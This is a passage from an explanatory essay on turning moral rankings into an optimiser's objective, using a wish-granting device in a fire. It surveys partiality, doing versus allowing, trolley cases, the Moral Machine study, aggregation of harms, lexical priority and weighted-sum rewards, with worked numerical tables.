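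Samuel Scheffler turned a similar concern into a rule in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He proposed that people may give their own interests and projects more weight than an impartial observer would, up to some multiple M. The wisher could refuse to sacrifice something she cares about unless the loss to others was more than M times as large. The rule allows this extra weight but doesn't require it, so a child who treated both victims alike would do nothing wrong.

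Defenders of impartiality can accept much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on impartiality describes Brad Hooker's distinction between applying rules impartially, making each decision out of impartial benevolence, and judging the rules themselves from an impartial standpoint. A rule that everyone should help their own parents first might be justified in the third way, because people usually know what their parents need. This is a good defence of visiting one's mother in hospital, but a weaker defence of letting a stranger get the worse injury, since that harms him more than it spares her.

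Shelly Kagan raised a more serious problem for Scheffler. If the wisher may count harm to her mother M times when deciding whether to help the bystander, the rule doesn't stop her from doing the same when deciding whether to *injure* him. A multiplier alone would therefore sometimes let her burn him to protect her mother.

### How much favouritism changes the ranking

A *partiality weight*, w, multiplies harm to the mother:

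total loss = w × (mother's loss) + (bystander's loss)

Suppose one of them will get a permanent burn with disability weight d. The loss is w × d × 12 if the mother gets it and d × 50 if the bystander does. The mother's burn counts as worse only if w is greater than 50/12, or about 4.2. Because d cancels out, this threshold is the same for the small burn and the large one. If the wisher ignores the years left, the two burns are equal before any favouritism, and the threshold falls to 1.

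| Pair | Mother's injury is worse if w exceeds | The same, ignoring years left |
|---|---|---|
| B or C | 4.2 | 1 |
| D or E | 4.2 | 1 |
| B or E | 35 | 8.4 |
| C or D | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| C or F | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| E or F | 0.56 | 0.14 |

In the last three rows, the mother's injury would count as worse even if the wisher didn't favour her. With a weight of 10, if one of them must be burned, the wisher would rather the same burn went to the bystander, but she would still accept a small burn to her mother to spare him a large one. With a weight of 40, she would let him get the large burn to spare her mother the small one.

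The threshold of 4.2 applies to a lifelong injury. A blister that heals in two weeks is equally bad for each of them, so the threshold is 1 whether or not she counts years. The first year of a large burn, spent in hospital and rehabilitation, is also about equally bad at any age. Including the short-term weight for that year lowers the threshold for D and E to about 3.9.

The wisher's earlier points already include some favouritism. She gave her mother's large burn 40 points for 12 years, or 3.3 a year, and the bystander's 60 points for 50 years, or 1.2 a year. If the scars are equally bad for both, this is a partiality weight of about 2.8. When she could only say that his burn was worth between 30 and 80 points, the weight was anywhere from 5.6 down to 2.1. The threshold of 4.2 lies inside that range, which is why she could not rank D and E. If she multiplied the mother's points by 5, she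 would be counting her favouritism twice, and the actual weight would be about 14.

### Letting it happen and bringing it about

A preference about who gets burned is not yet a reason to burn anyone. Suppose the fire will kill the mother unless something happens that leaves the bystander with a large burn. The score prefers E to F, by 6.75 healthy years to 12. But the fire could reach E in several ways:

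- firefighters go in for the mother, and while they are inside the fire spreads to the bystander;
- the wish-granting device turns the flames away from her room and towards him;
- the device throws him into the doorway, where his body holds back the flames while she escapes.

According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, it is harder to justify doing harm than allowing it. The essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* illustrates the doctrine with Maria, who must choose between her own life and Wilfred's. It seems permissible for her to save herself by letting him die, but not by running him over. An onlooker could reasonably stop her from running him over, but could not reasonably force her to rescue him.

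Philosophers disagree about how to draw the line, and Woollard (2024) reviews the main proposals in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. For Philippa Foot, a person does harm by starting or sustaining a harmful sequence of events and allows harm by failing to stop one. Warren Quinn relied on the difference between action and inaction. Kagan and Jonathan Bennett proposed tests based on what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. The Outcome Pump is hard to classify under any of these proposals. It only resets time, so it lights no fires and pushes nobody, but it can make an otherwise unlikely burn almost certain. A rule against doing harm would need to specify whether this counts.

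Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters. James Rachels imagined one man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and just watches. The two men seem equally bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Quinn replied that the doctrine is mainly about what can justify a harm. Neither man has any justification, so the example doesn't test whether doing harm needs a stronger one than allowing it.

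Turning the flames towards the bystander resembles the *trolley problem*, which began with Foot's case of a driver who can steer a runaway tram away from five people and onto one. Judith Jarvis Thomson added a passer-by who can divert the trolley by throwing a switch, and another who can stop it only by pushing a large man into its path. Most people accept throwing the switch and reject pushing the man, although one person dies either way.

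A common explanation is that pushing the large man uses him as a means. The rescue depends on his body, whereas the five would survive even if the side track were empty. In a related account by Frances Kamm, turning the trolley both frees the five and leads to the harm to the one person. With the large man, the harm has to come first and produce the rescue. Both explanations count more against throwing the bystander into the doorway than against redirecting the flames.

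Thomson later decided that even throwing the switch was wrong. She imagined a third option, in which the passer-by turns the trolley onto herself. Few people would do that, and Thomson argued that someone who would not make the sacrifice has no right to impose it on a stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes two replies: some people would make the sacrifice, and in many real situations nobody has that option. The wisher can still ask whether she would turn the fire on herself to save her mother. If she would not, she should at least hesitate before turning it on him.

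### Scoring the path as well as the end

A score based only on final injuries must treat the three routes to E alike, because the bystander gets the same burn in each. The fault is in the description of the outcomes, and the wisher can correct it by adding attributes for how each injury came about. Useful attributes include whether the device caused the burn, whether the rescue depended on the burn, whether the victim agreed to the risk, and who caused the danger.

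Suppose she multiplies the bystander's loss by 1 if the fire spreads to him, by 1.5 if the device redirects it toward him, and by 3 if the device uses him as a shield. These figures are invented for illustration.

| How the fire ends | Loss with w = 1 | Loss with w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| E: the fire spreads to him | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| E: the device redirects the fire | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| F: the mother dies | 12 | 60 |
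| E: the device uses him as a shield | 20.3 | 20.3 |

Without favouritism, the device may save the mother by redirecting the fire but not by using the bystander as a shield. A partiality weight of 5 permits both methods. The multiplier would have to be at least 8.9 to keep the shield ranked below her death, and any increase in w would raise that figure. These results illustrate Kagan's objection, which the wisher could avoid by applying her partiality weight only to harms the device allows, or by banning some routes outright.

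If the bystander volunteers to hold the door open, knowing that he may get burned, using his help no longer wrongs him, and a multiplier of 3 seems unjustified. Adding a fixed bonus for consent would not capture this, because consent changes how much another attribute matters. This is similar to Kamm's *principle of contextual interaction*, the idea that the same feature can matter in one setting and not in another.

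Responsibility for the danger is more controversial. If the bystander started the fire, many people would rather he got burned than anyone else, and the wisher could give him a multiplier below 1. Adler argues that letting desert change the weight of people's gains and losses leads to inconsistencies, at least on his account of claims.

### Whose preferences may the wish use?

So far the wisher has chosen all the numbers, although the bystander may have to live with the result for fifty years. The bystander's family would choose different numbers. Suppose his mother also has a partiality weight of 5, so she counts his losses five times and the older woman's once, while the wisher does the reverse. If the device adds their scores, each victim's losses count six times. The favouritism cancels out, and the choice between D and E again depends on comparing 50 years with 12. This works only if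 each victim has someone equally devoted whose scores the device includes, so a man with no family would be at a disadvantage.

Another option is to ask the public. The best-known attempt is *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues. They built a website where visitors decided whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each session had 13 dilemmas. The groups varied in nine ways, including species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

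Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old, so in a direct choice they spared the young about three times in four. They also tended to favour people of higher status and people who were crossing legally. They only weakly preferred staying on course, so they cared much less about the difference between acting and not acting than the doctrine of doing and allowing would suggest. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries, and stronger in a group that included much of Latin America.

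Awad and colleagues acknowledged that their respondents were mostly young, male and college-educated, and these people had also chosen to take part. The format was a problem too, because it made people choose. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added an option to treat both groups equally, and most people took it for features such as age and sex. The dilemmas also involved certain deaths and nobody's relatives, so they provide little evidence about burns and none about how far a child may favour her mother. And a majority can be prejudiced. Respondents were less inclined to save a homeless person than an executive, which hardly anyone would defend as a rule for a machine. (The same worry applies to taking the weights from a language model, which may favour some people over others without anyone having chosen it.)

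An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry had already rejected such preferences as a basis for programming cars. The ninth of the 20 rules for automated driving that it published in 2017 prohibits any distinction between victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. The rule also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although under it general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It also forbids people who create the risks of driving to sacrifice people who are not involved.

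Awad and colleagues point out that this rule conflicts with the strong public preference for sparing the young. The rule would also change the ranking of the burns. The bystander's extra years come from his age, so a device following the rule could not use them to rank E below D. The rule does not name family ties, but a partiality weight would go against its spirit. If neither age nor family ties count, D and E tie, and so do B and C. The rule is least helpful with E and F, because saving the mother's life would mean burning a man who was never in the building.

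## Decide whether many small burns can outweigh one grave injury

In outcomes A to F, the fire hurts at most one person. If there were a crowd outside the building, it could hurt dozens, and the wisher would need a way to combine their injuries into one judgement, a step philosophers call *aggregation*.

The obvious way to compare many small burns with one grave injury is to add up the healthy years lost. The mother loses 12 by dying and a bystander of 30 loses 0.8 to an itchy scar, so sixteen such scars count as worse than her death. On the wisher's points scale, fifteen are enough, because the death counts for 100 points and each scar for 7.1. Many people would find this hard to accept even if the victim were not the wisher's mother.

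Suppose from here on that everyone in danger is a 30-year-old stranger, so that age and favouritism play no part and only the disability weights matter. About 8.4 small burns then equal one large burn (0.135/0.016), and 62.5 equal a death (1/0.016).

### Adding up

Yudkowsky posed an extreme version of the question in *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (October 2007). He asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye, and he thinks the specks are worse. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion threes.

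In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) imagines a vast number of people whose fairly minor headaches will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. He argues that some finite number of headaches would make the killing permissible, at least for consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their outcomes.

Norcross thinks most people already accept something similar. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives in the US every year, and its main drawback would be inconvenience, yet few people think the government has a duty to impose one. Someone might object that nobody can identify the people who die because of higher limits. Norcross replies with the example of a governor who learns that a handful of people have survived a disaster in New York. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether the governor orders soldiers to find and kill the survivors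 or bombs the city, in which case nobody ever learns who they were.

Carlson (*Aggregating harms*, 2008) calls the comparison between speed limits and headaches dubious. One difference is that nearly everyone who faces the extra risk on the road also gets shorter journeys, whereas the person who dies to stop the headaches gets no benefit.

Yudkowsky answers people who find the dust-speck verdict absurd by arguing that intuitions tend to ignore quantity. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (2008), he cites a finding that people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. In another study, people gave far more to treat one sick child than to treat a group of eight, although the target amount was the same.

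This is a good reason to distrust a feeling about 3^^^3 dust specks, but a much weaker reason to distrust one about sixteen scars, because anyone can picture sixteen people with itchy scars, one at a time if necessary. If the wisher still thinks the death is worse, the mistake is more likely to be in the disability weights or in adding the harms together than in her imagination.

One reader of the dust-speck essay gives an argument for adding up harms across people that relies only on impartiality. In a smaller version, five people have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points of pain. Adding one point to each person gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Adding five points to the person with none gives 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two results differ only in who has which pain, so an impartial person has to rank them equally, and five one-point harms are as bad as one five-point harm. But the argument depends on the starting levels.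 If nobody starts in pain, the choice is between five people with 1 point and one person with 5, and impartiality alone does not rank those outcomes.

### Whether numbers count at all

In *Should the numbers count?*, Taurek (1977) rejects adding up different people's harms. The discomfort of many people with minor headaches, he writes, "does not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine." When someone claims that five deaths are worse than one, he asks for whom they are worse, since each of the six people would lose only one life. In his view, a rescuer who can save either the five or the one should toss a coin, which gives all six the same chance of survival.

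Taurek argues, in part, that because the one person may save himself rather than the five, a rescuer may also save him rather than the five. Parfit (1978) objects in *Innumerate Ethics* that this kind of reasoning would permit too much. If people may relieve their own minor pain before a stranger's agony, a rescuer would have no duty to relieve one stranger's agony rather than another's minor pain. In the fire, a firefighter would be free to spare one stranger a blister and let another suffer the large burn. More plausibly, the permission to favour oneself or one's mother does not extend to a firefighter who knows neither victim.

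The number of people harmed can also matter without anyone adding their harms together. Suppose one rescue spares Ann a large burn, and another spares Bob and Carol an equally bad burn each. Sparing Ann alone is as good as sparing Bob alone, because only the names differ. Sparing both Bob and Carol is better than sparing Bob alone, because it is better for Carol and worse for nobody. So sparing Bob and Carol is better than sparing Ann. Someone who agrees with Taurek could reply that neither sparing Ann alone nor sparing Bob alone is better, but that this doesn't make them equally good.

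Rob Lawlor adds in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* that tossing a coin can be right even if numbers count. If we can save either 1,000,000 people or 1,000,001 others, giving everyone a fair chance may matter more than saving one extra life.

A similar argument supports adding up harms, but it needs the stronger assumption that a comparison of two outcomes depends only on how much each person gains or loses in moving from one to the other. Suppose Ann loses 4 points and Bob loses none in the first outcome, while each loses 2 in the second. Moving from the first to the second makes Ann 2 points better off and Bob 2 points worse off. So does moving from a third outcome, in which only Ann loses 2 points, to a fourth, in which only Bob does. The third and fourth are equally bad because only the names differ, so under this assumption the first and second are equally bad too. Repeating this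 reasoning leads to comparing outcomes by their total losses, for any fixed group of people.

The assumption is controversial because it ignores how badly off each person ends up. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) compares five people who each suffer a certain amount of pain with one person who suffers five times that amount. Someone could think the single large pain is the greater loss and still hold that five people suffering the smaller pain is worse than one person suffering it, because the other four should count for something.

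### Counting only injuries of comparable severity

Many philosophers want a rule between Taurek's and the plain sum. In T. M. Scanlon's best-known case, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on a man's arm and is giving him painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks someone should free him at once, however many millions are watching.

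In a related case from Frances Kamm, a rescuer can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm argues that the sore throat should not decide whom the rescuer saves.

Yet many people do think that enough serious injuries can outweigh a death. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a principle meant to explain both reactions. It favours saving a large number of people from being permanently bedridden over saving one from death, but also favours saving one from death over sparing any number of people a very minor harm. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets out the principle in five steps:

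1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if the rescuer cannot satisfy all of them.
3. A claim is stronger the more the help would benefit the person, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim is *relevant* only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. The rescuer should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

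The fourth step needs a cut-off. Voorhoeve's test is whether people may avoid a smaller harm to themselves rather than prevent a greater harm to a stranger. Someone may plausibly save their own hand rather than a stranger's life, but may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. A doctoral thesis by Van Gils discusses the objection that this test begs the question.

Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim, and that strength depends only on the disability weight. A small burn is 12% as severe as a large one, so nine small burns outweigh one large burn. A large burn is 13.5% as severe as death, so eight large burns outweigh one death. But a small burn is only 1.6% as severe as death, which is below the one-tenth threshold, so no number of small burns can outweigh a death. Many people give similar answers when asked about such cases.

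### Step by step from a death to a scar

The *spectrum argument* is a serious challenge to this middle view. It starts with one death and replaces it with an injury a tenth less severe that happens to ten people. That seems worse. The next step makes the injury another tenth milder and again multiplies the number of people by ten. After 40 steps, the injury is milder than the itchy scar. If every step made things worse, then a very large number of scars is worse than a death. (There would be 10⁴⁰ scarred people, far more than have ever lived.)

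Larger steps in severity require fewer people. Many would still agree that ten people having an injury half as severe is worse than one person having the original, and six such steps are enough to get from a grave injury to a small burn.

| Step | Disability weight | People | Plain sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 (death) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 100 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1,000 | 125 |
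| 4 | 0.063 | 10,000 | 625 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 100,000 | 3,125 |
| 6 | 0.016 (small burn) | 1,000,000 | 15,625 |

Eight more steps would reach a scald milder than the two-week blister, with a hundred trillion victims.

The argument does not depend on the last column, because someone can think ten injuries are worse than one injury twice as severe without thinking they are exactly five times as bad. So the argument supports the conclusion that a million scars are worse than a death, but not the plain sum's result that 63 are.

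Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject something earlier:

- Someone who thinks no number of lesser injuries can outweigh a death rejects the first step. Norcross asks whether such a person really believes that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.
- Taurek rejects every step, because he does not think that more victims make an outcome worse.
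- A defender of the middle view can accept all six steps. Each injury is half as severe as the one before, which is well above the cut-off of a tenth. But the defender denies that the million scars are worse than the death, and so rejects *transitivity*, the principle that if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z.

*Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, a 2026 post by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues in small steps, each hard to reject, that many milder burns can outweigh a worse one. It compares one person in scalding water at 200 degrees with a hundred people at 199.99 degrees, then keeps lowering the temperature in the same way. Anyone who rejects a step has to say that cooling the water by a hundredth of a degree makes a burn so much less important that no number of the cooler burns can outweigh one at the previous temperature.

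A commenter on the post replies that a trillion raindrops at 20°C never add up to the heat of a bolt of plasma, and that agony may likewise be a different brain state from mild discomfort. This would explain why one person's minor pains do not build up into agony. But Bentham's Bulldog claims only that more pains are worse, not that different people's pains merge. The objection also seems weaker for burns than for dust specks, because burns range from slightly reddened skin to deep tissue damage without an obvious break.

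Carlson argues that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. Any version that assumes only that enough *slightly* milder injuries can outweigh any given injury has at least a gap, because the steps could keep shrinking. The weights could go from 0.2 to 0.15, 0.125, 0.1125 and so on without ever getting below 0.1. Steps of a fixed proportion, like those in the table, close the gap, but each step is then larger and harder to accept.

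### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin, following Stuart Rachels, thinks "worse than" isn't transitive. His example compares pains within one very long life. Two years of torture seem better than four years of slightly milder torture, which seem better than eight years of something milder still. After 24 steps, the pain is only that of a mild hangnail, but it lasts more than 32 million years. Yet Temkin thinks the two years of torture are worse than the hangnail, however long it lasts.

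Norcross doubts that anyone can judge this. Two years out of 32 million is about the same proportion as 2.6 minutes out of eighty years, and nobody has any idea what a million years with a hangnail would be like.

He also finds a problem in the scores Temkin uses to explain his view. The hangnail's badness can approach 1 but never pass it, however long it lasts, while two years of torture score 7. But each life in the series is worse than the last, so the scores must keep rising from 7 and can never fall to 1. The same constraint applies to any objective that assigns one number to each outcome. If a million scars must score lower than a death, at least one step in the table has to lower the score.

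Rejecting transitivity can also leave a person with no acceptable choice. Norcross imagines a runaway trolley with three cars. If the driver does nothing, one car goes down each of three tracks, causing one death on the first, a million broken legs on the second and ten billion mild headaches on the third. He can instead press one of three buttons, each of which sends all the cars down a different track and causes only the harm on that track. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches and the headaches are better than the death, then whichever button he presses, another would have been better.

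A later argument has only two steps. Norcross (1998) says in *Great harms from small benefits grow* that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. He also says that each of the five million would be better off running that risk than having a moderate headache all day. If both claims are true, one death is better than five million such headaches.

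The second step is very hard to reject if lifelong scars replace the headaches, because the 1.6% risk of death that matches the scar's disability weight is 16,000 times the risk here.

Someone who holds the middle view can block the first step by judging each person's claim by the risk that person runs. A one-in-a-million risk is then far too weak to be relevant to a certain death, so the rescuer should save the one and let about five of the others die, which is hard to believe. They could instead count the five deaths that will probably happen, even though nobody knows who the victims will be. But then the first step holds, and the middle view has to reject transitivity again.

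### When a third group needs help

With the cut-off of a tenth, the middle view goes round in a circle. Suppose a rescuer can help only one of these groups.

| Choice | Sum of disability weights | Group to help |
|---|---|---|
| One death or eight large burns | 1 or 1.08 | the eight |
| Eight large burns or 68 small burns | 1.08 or 1.09 | the 68 |
| 68 small burns or one death | 1.09 (not relevant) or 1 | the one |

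If all three groups need help at once, the person facing death has the strongest claim. The small burns are not relevant compared with a death, so the rescuer helps the eight. If the person facing death then escapes through a window, the small burns become relevant, and the rescuer should leave the eight and help the 68, even though the rescuer was never going to help the person who escaped.

It is odd that an option nobody would take can decide the choice between two others. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that this circular pattern of choice causes two problems for Voorhoeve's theory and that his attempt to solve them fails. A defender can reply that adding a person whose life is at stake does more than add an option. If a claim's relevance depends on the claims it competes with, that person's presence can also change whether it is acceptable to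 ask someone to bear a large burn so that others avoid scars.

This reply is reasonable for a person deciding whom to help, since the middle view may be about what rescuers owe to people rather than which outcomes are better. It does not work for the Outcome Pump, which gives each outcome a probability of standing, because probabilities cannot rank outcomes in a circle.

Defenders have focused more on how to apply the cut-off when a group contains people with different injuries. *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance* (Hart, 2022) distinguishes global from local relevance. Roughly, a global rule compares each claim with the strongest claim in the whole choice, while a local rule compares it with the claims it competes against.

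Suppose a rescuer can help either one person facing a large burn or nine people facing small burns. Both rules favour the nine. Then one person facing death joins each group. Under a global rule, the small burns no longer count, so the rescuer should switch to the group with the large burn, even though the same harm was added to both sides. Under a local rule, the two deaths cancel out, so the rescuer should still help the group with the nine.

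Local rules have trouble with Kamm's sore throat case, in which we can either save one person's life or save another's and cure a third person's sore throat. Once the two lives cancel out, nothing is left to weigh against the sore throat, so it seems to determine who lives. A global rule avoids this because it never counts a sore throat when a life is at stake.

Van Gils develops a more precise local rule, "sequential claims-matching", which must specify the order in which to match claims and what to do with any leftover part of a claim. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2023) responds to another argument against the middle view, made by Joe Horton. It concludes that Horton's argument does not refute the view but narrows the range of acceptable versions.

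### Extra weight for the worst injuries

A wisher who dislikes the plain sum can still add up the injuries but give severe ones more weight. A simple way is to square the severity of each person's injury before adding. For example, one 10-point burn counts as less harm than three people with 4-point burns under the plain sum (10 versus 12), but as more harm when the severities are squared (100 versus 48).

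| Rule | One 10-point burn | Three 4-point burns | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 | 12 | three smaller burns |
| Sum of squares | 100 | 48 | one larger burn |

A penalty like this is *convex*, meaning each extra point of severity counts for more than the one before. Squaring is an arbitrary choice, since any power above about 1.2 would reverse the plain sum's result here. The wisher has to decide how steep the curve should be.

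Squaring raises the number of small injuries needed to outweigh a large one, but some number is always enough. Seven 4-point burns score 112 and so outweigh the 10-point burn. With the disability weights, about 71 small burns equal one large burn, up from 8.4, and about 3,900 equal a death, up from 62.5. This may be enough for the wisher. If she objected only to sixteen or even 63 scars outweighing a death, she doesn't need a rule under which no number could.

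The penalty also keeps the ranking transitive and gives each outcome one number the pump can use. Supporters of the penalty have to accept both the steps and the conclusion of the spectrum argument. If ten injuries of half the severity replace one injury, the sum of the squared severities is 2.5 times as large, so each step in the table still makes things worse.

Squaring the severity of an injury is not quite the same as giving priority to people who are badly off. A healthy, rich man with a 10-point burn may still be better off than three people with chronic illnesses and 4-point burns. Adler defends a more equal distribution of lifetime well-being in the form of the *Pigou-Dalton axiom*, which favours moving a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, as long as the first does not end up below where the second began. To follow him, the wisher would have to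 apply the curve to each person's lifetime well-being. At the very least, she should square each person's total severity instead of squaring each injury separately, because two 5-point burns on the same man would otherwise score 50 instead of 100.

Squaring the penalties causes a further difficulty when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose only one person is in danger, and he faces either a certain 6-point burn or an even chance of a 10-point burn. The average squared penalty is 36 for the certain burn and 50 for the gamble, so the device gives him the certain burn. But his average loss from the gamble is 5 points, which is less than 6. If the points measure what he would choose for himself under risk, he would prefer the gamble, and no one else has a competing claim.

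The wisher could instead square each person's average loss. The gamble then scores 25 and the device chooses it. But if a coin decides which of two people gets a 10-point burn, each loses 5 points on average, so the penalty is 50, the same as if both were certain to get a 5-point burn. One of them will still get a 10-point burn, which the penalty was supposed to make worse than two 5-point burns.

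### Putting death before every burn

Some people think no number of burns is worse than a death. They can give death lexical priority, so that burns count only when outcomes tie on deaths. All four rules give a clear ranking in the following cases.

| Choice | Plain sum | Squares | Middle view | Lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large burn or nine small burns | nine small | one large | nine small | nine small |
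| One death or eight large burns | eight large | death | eight large | death |
| One death or 68 small burns | 68 small | death | death | death |
| One death or a million small burns | million small | million small | death | death |

Each entry is the worse of the two outcomes. The lexical rule here adds up burns when the deaths are equal.

Lexical priority becomes unusable when outcomes are uncertain, as they always are in a fire, although it looks strict but usable when they are certain. Suppose one route out of the building burns nobody, and another gives a thousand people large burns but lowers the chance of a death by one in a billion. The lexical rule requires the second route, no matter how many people it burns.

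Ties would almost never happen either, because nearly everything a device does slightly changes somebody's chance of dying. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, Yudkowsky repeats Peter Norvig's point about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose First Law forbids harming people or letting them come to harm. If that law had strict priority, the other two would never affect what a robot did. Yudkowsky also observes that people who say no amount of money is worth a life will drive an extra mile to save $10.

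Lexical priority conflicts with *continuity*, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. If A is better than D and D is better than F, continuity requires some gamble between A and F to be better than D and another to be worse. So the wisher must prefer a gamble between no injury and death to a certain large burn if the chance of death is small enough. Under lexical priority, the wisher prefers the burn whenever the chance of death is above zero.

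This is also why a standard gamble cannot measure a burn for someone with this view. The person would refuse the operation at any risk of death, so the burn would get a weight of 0, however bad it was.

Such a ranking can be complete and free of cycles, but it needs two numbers for each prospect, expected deaths and expected burns. The device compares expected deaths first, and compares expected burns only if expected deaths are equal. Adler makes a similar point about well-being, which a single scale may not be able to measure if some of its sources take lexical priority over others.

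Bentham's Bulldog relays an argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer. Suppose it is right to accept a one-in-a-billion risk of death to spare one person a small burn. If the right choice in one fire doesn't depend on what happens in others, it is also right to accept that risk in a billion separate fires. Together, those choices would spare a billion people small burns and cause about one death. Someone who rejects that trade must either reject the risk in at least some of the fires or accept that the right choice in one fire can depend on distant fires it cannot affect.

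### Ignoring very small risks

The wisher could make the natural fix, which is to give death lexical priority only when the chance of causing one is above a threshold, say one in a million, and to ignore smaller chances.

This makes a tiny difference in risk decisive. The device must not run a risk of 1.01 in a million to spare a whole crowd large burns, but it may run a risk of 0.99 in a million to spare one man a blister. Any other threshold would create the same problem at a different level of risk.

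Small risks also add up. Suppose opening a vent spares someone a large burn and raises the chance of a death by 0.6 in a million. The rule permits opening either of two such vents but forbids opening both, because the combined risk is 1.2 in a million. An optimiser that evaluates each vent separately will open both. It could get almost any plan past the threshold by dividing the plan into small enough steps.

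Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem for absolute moral rules in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. He may be doing it on purpose or may be innocent. A rule against killing the innocent could permit the shot if the chance that he is innocent is below some threshold. With two such skiers on different slopes, each one's chance of being innocent may be below the threshold while the chance that at least one is innocent is above it. The rule then permits each shot on its own but forbids taking both.

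Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that rules of this kind protect individuals. On their view, each skier's own chance of being innocent is what matters, so nobody has a reason to add the chances together. This is a good answer if the rule is about what people may do to a particular person. It is less useful to someone who thinks that no number of burns can outweigh a death. If two million vents each endanger a different person, everyone's risk stays below the threshold, and the device prevents two million large burns but causes about one death. That may be the right result, but she meant to rule out that trade.

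She could apply the threshold to everything the device ever does, so that it can't divide up a plan to get around the threshold. But then whether it may rescue someone today would depend on how much of its allowance it had used in earlier fires.

A high but finite exchange rate avoids these problems. Suppose the wisher counts a death as 100,000 times as bad as a large burn. Cutting the risk of death by one in a billion is then worth only a ten-thousandth of a large burn, so the device will not burn a thousand people to achieve it. It will accept an extra risk of death of up to one in 100,000 to spare someone a large burn. There is no threshold at which a tiny change in risk abruptly changes the decision, and dividing up the plan gains nothing. The wisher has to accept that 100,001 large burns would outweigh a death, but no fire outside her mother's building will burn that many people.

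## Write the ranking into an objective

The wisher now has rates for trading burns against deaths, but she must turn them into an objective before an optimiser can use them. She could supply a single score, a limit on some harms, an order of priorities, a set of labelled examples or a page of written principles. Not all of these preserve her ranking, so she needs to know what an optimiser does with each.

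Much of the research is about *reinforcement learning*, in which an AI system tries actions and receives a number, the *reward*, after each one. It learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much total reward as possible. Harms count as negative rewards.

### Weighted sums

The simplest objective multiplies each harm by a weight and adds the results. The weights are swing weights, so they are correct only for a stated range of harms. Suppose the device can follow one of three policies in a fire. In the table, w is the weight on the mother's harm and 1 − w is the weight on the bystander's.

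| Policy | Harm to mother | Harm to bystander | Weighted sum | Weighted sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the mother | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 100(1 − w) |
| Split the harm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Protect the bystander | 10 | 0 | 10w | 100w |

The optimiser chooses the policy with the lowest total. Splitting the harm beats protecting the mother only if w is below 0.4, and beats protecting the bystander only if w is above 0.6. No w meets both conditions, so the optimiser never splits the harm. If the designer squares the harms first, splitting wins for any w between 0.36 and 0.64.

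Tuning the weights of the plain sum doesn't help. With w at 0.45, the device gives the mother all 10 points of harm. A designer who finds this too harsh on her might raise w to 0.55, hoping for a compromise, but the device then gives all 10 points to the bystander.

A graph with the mother's harm on one axis and the bystander's on the other shows why. The straight line between the two extreme policies passes through (5, 5), and the policy at (6, 6) lies beyond that line, further from zero harm. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours a trade-off in such a position.

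This may not be a fault. If the device tossed a coin between the two extreme policies, each person's expected harm would be 5 points, which is less than 6. Someone who cares only about each person's expected harm should therefore prefer the coin toss. The plain sum goes wrong only if the wisher minds one person actually ending up with 10 points.

### When a single reward is enough

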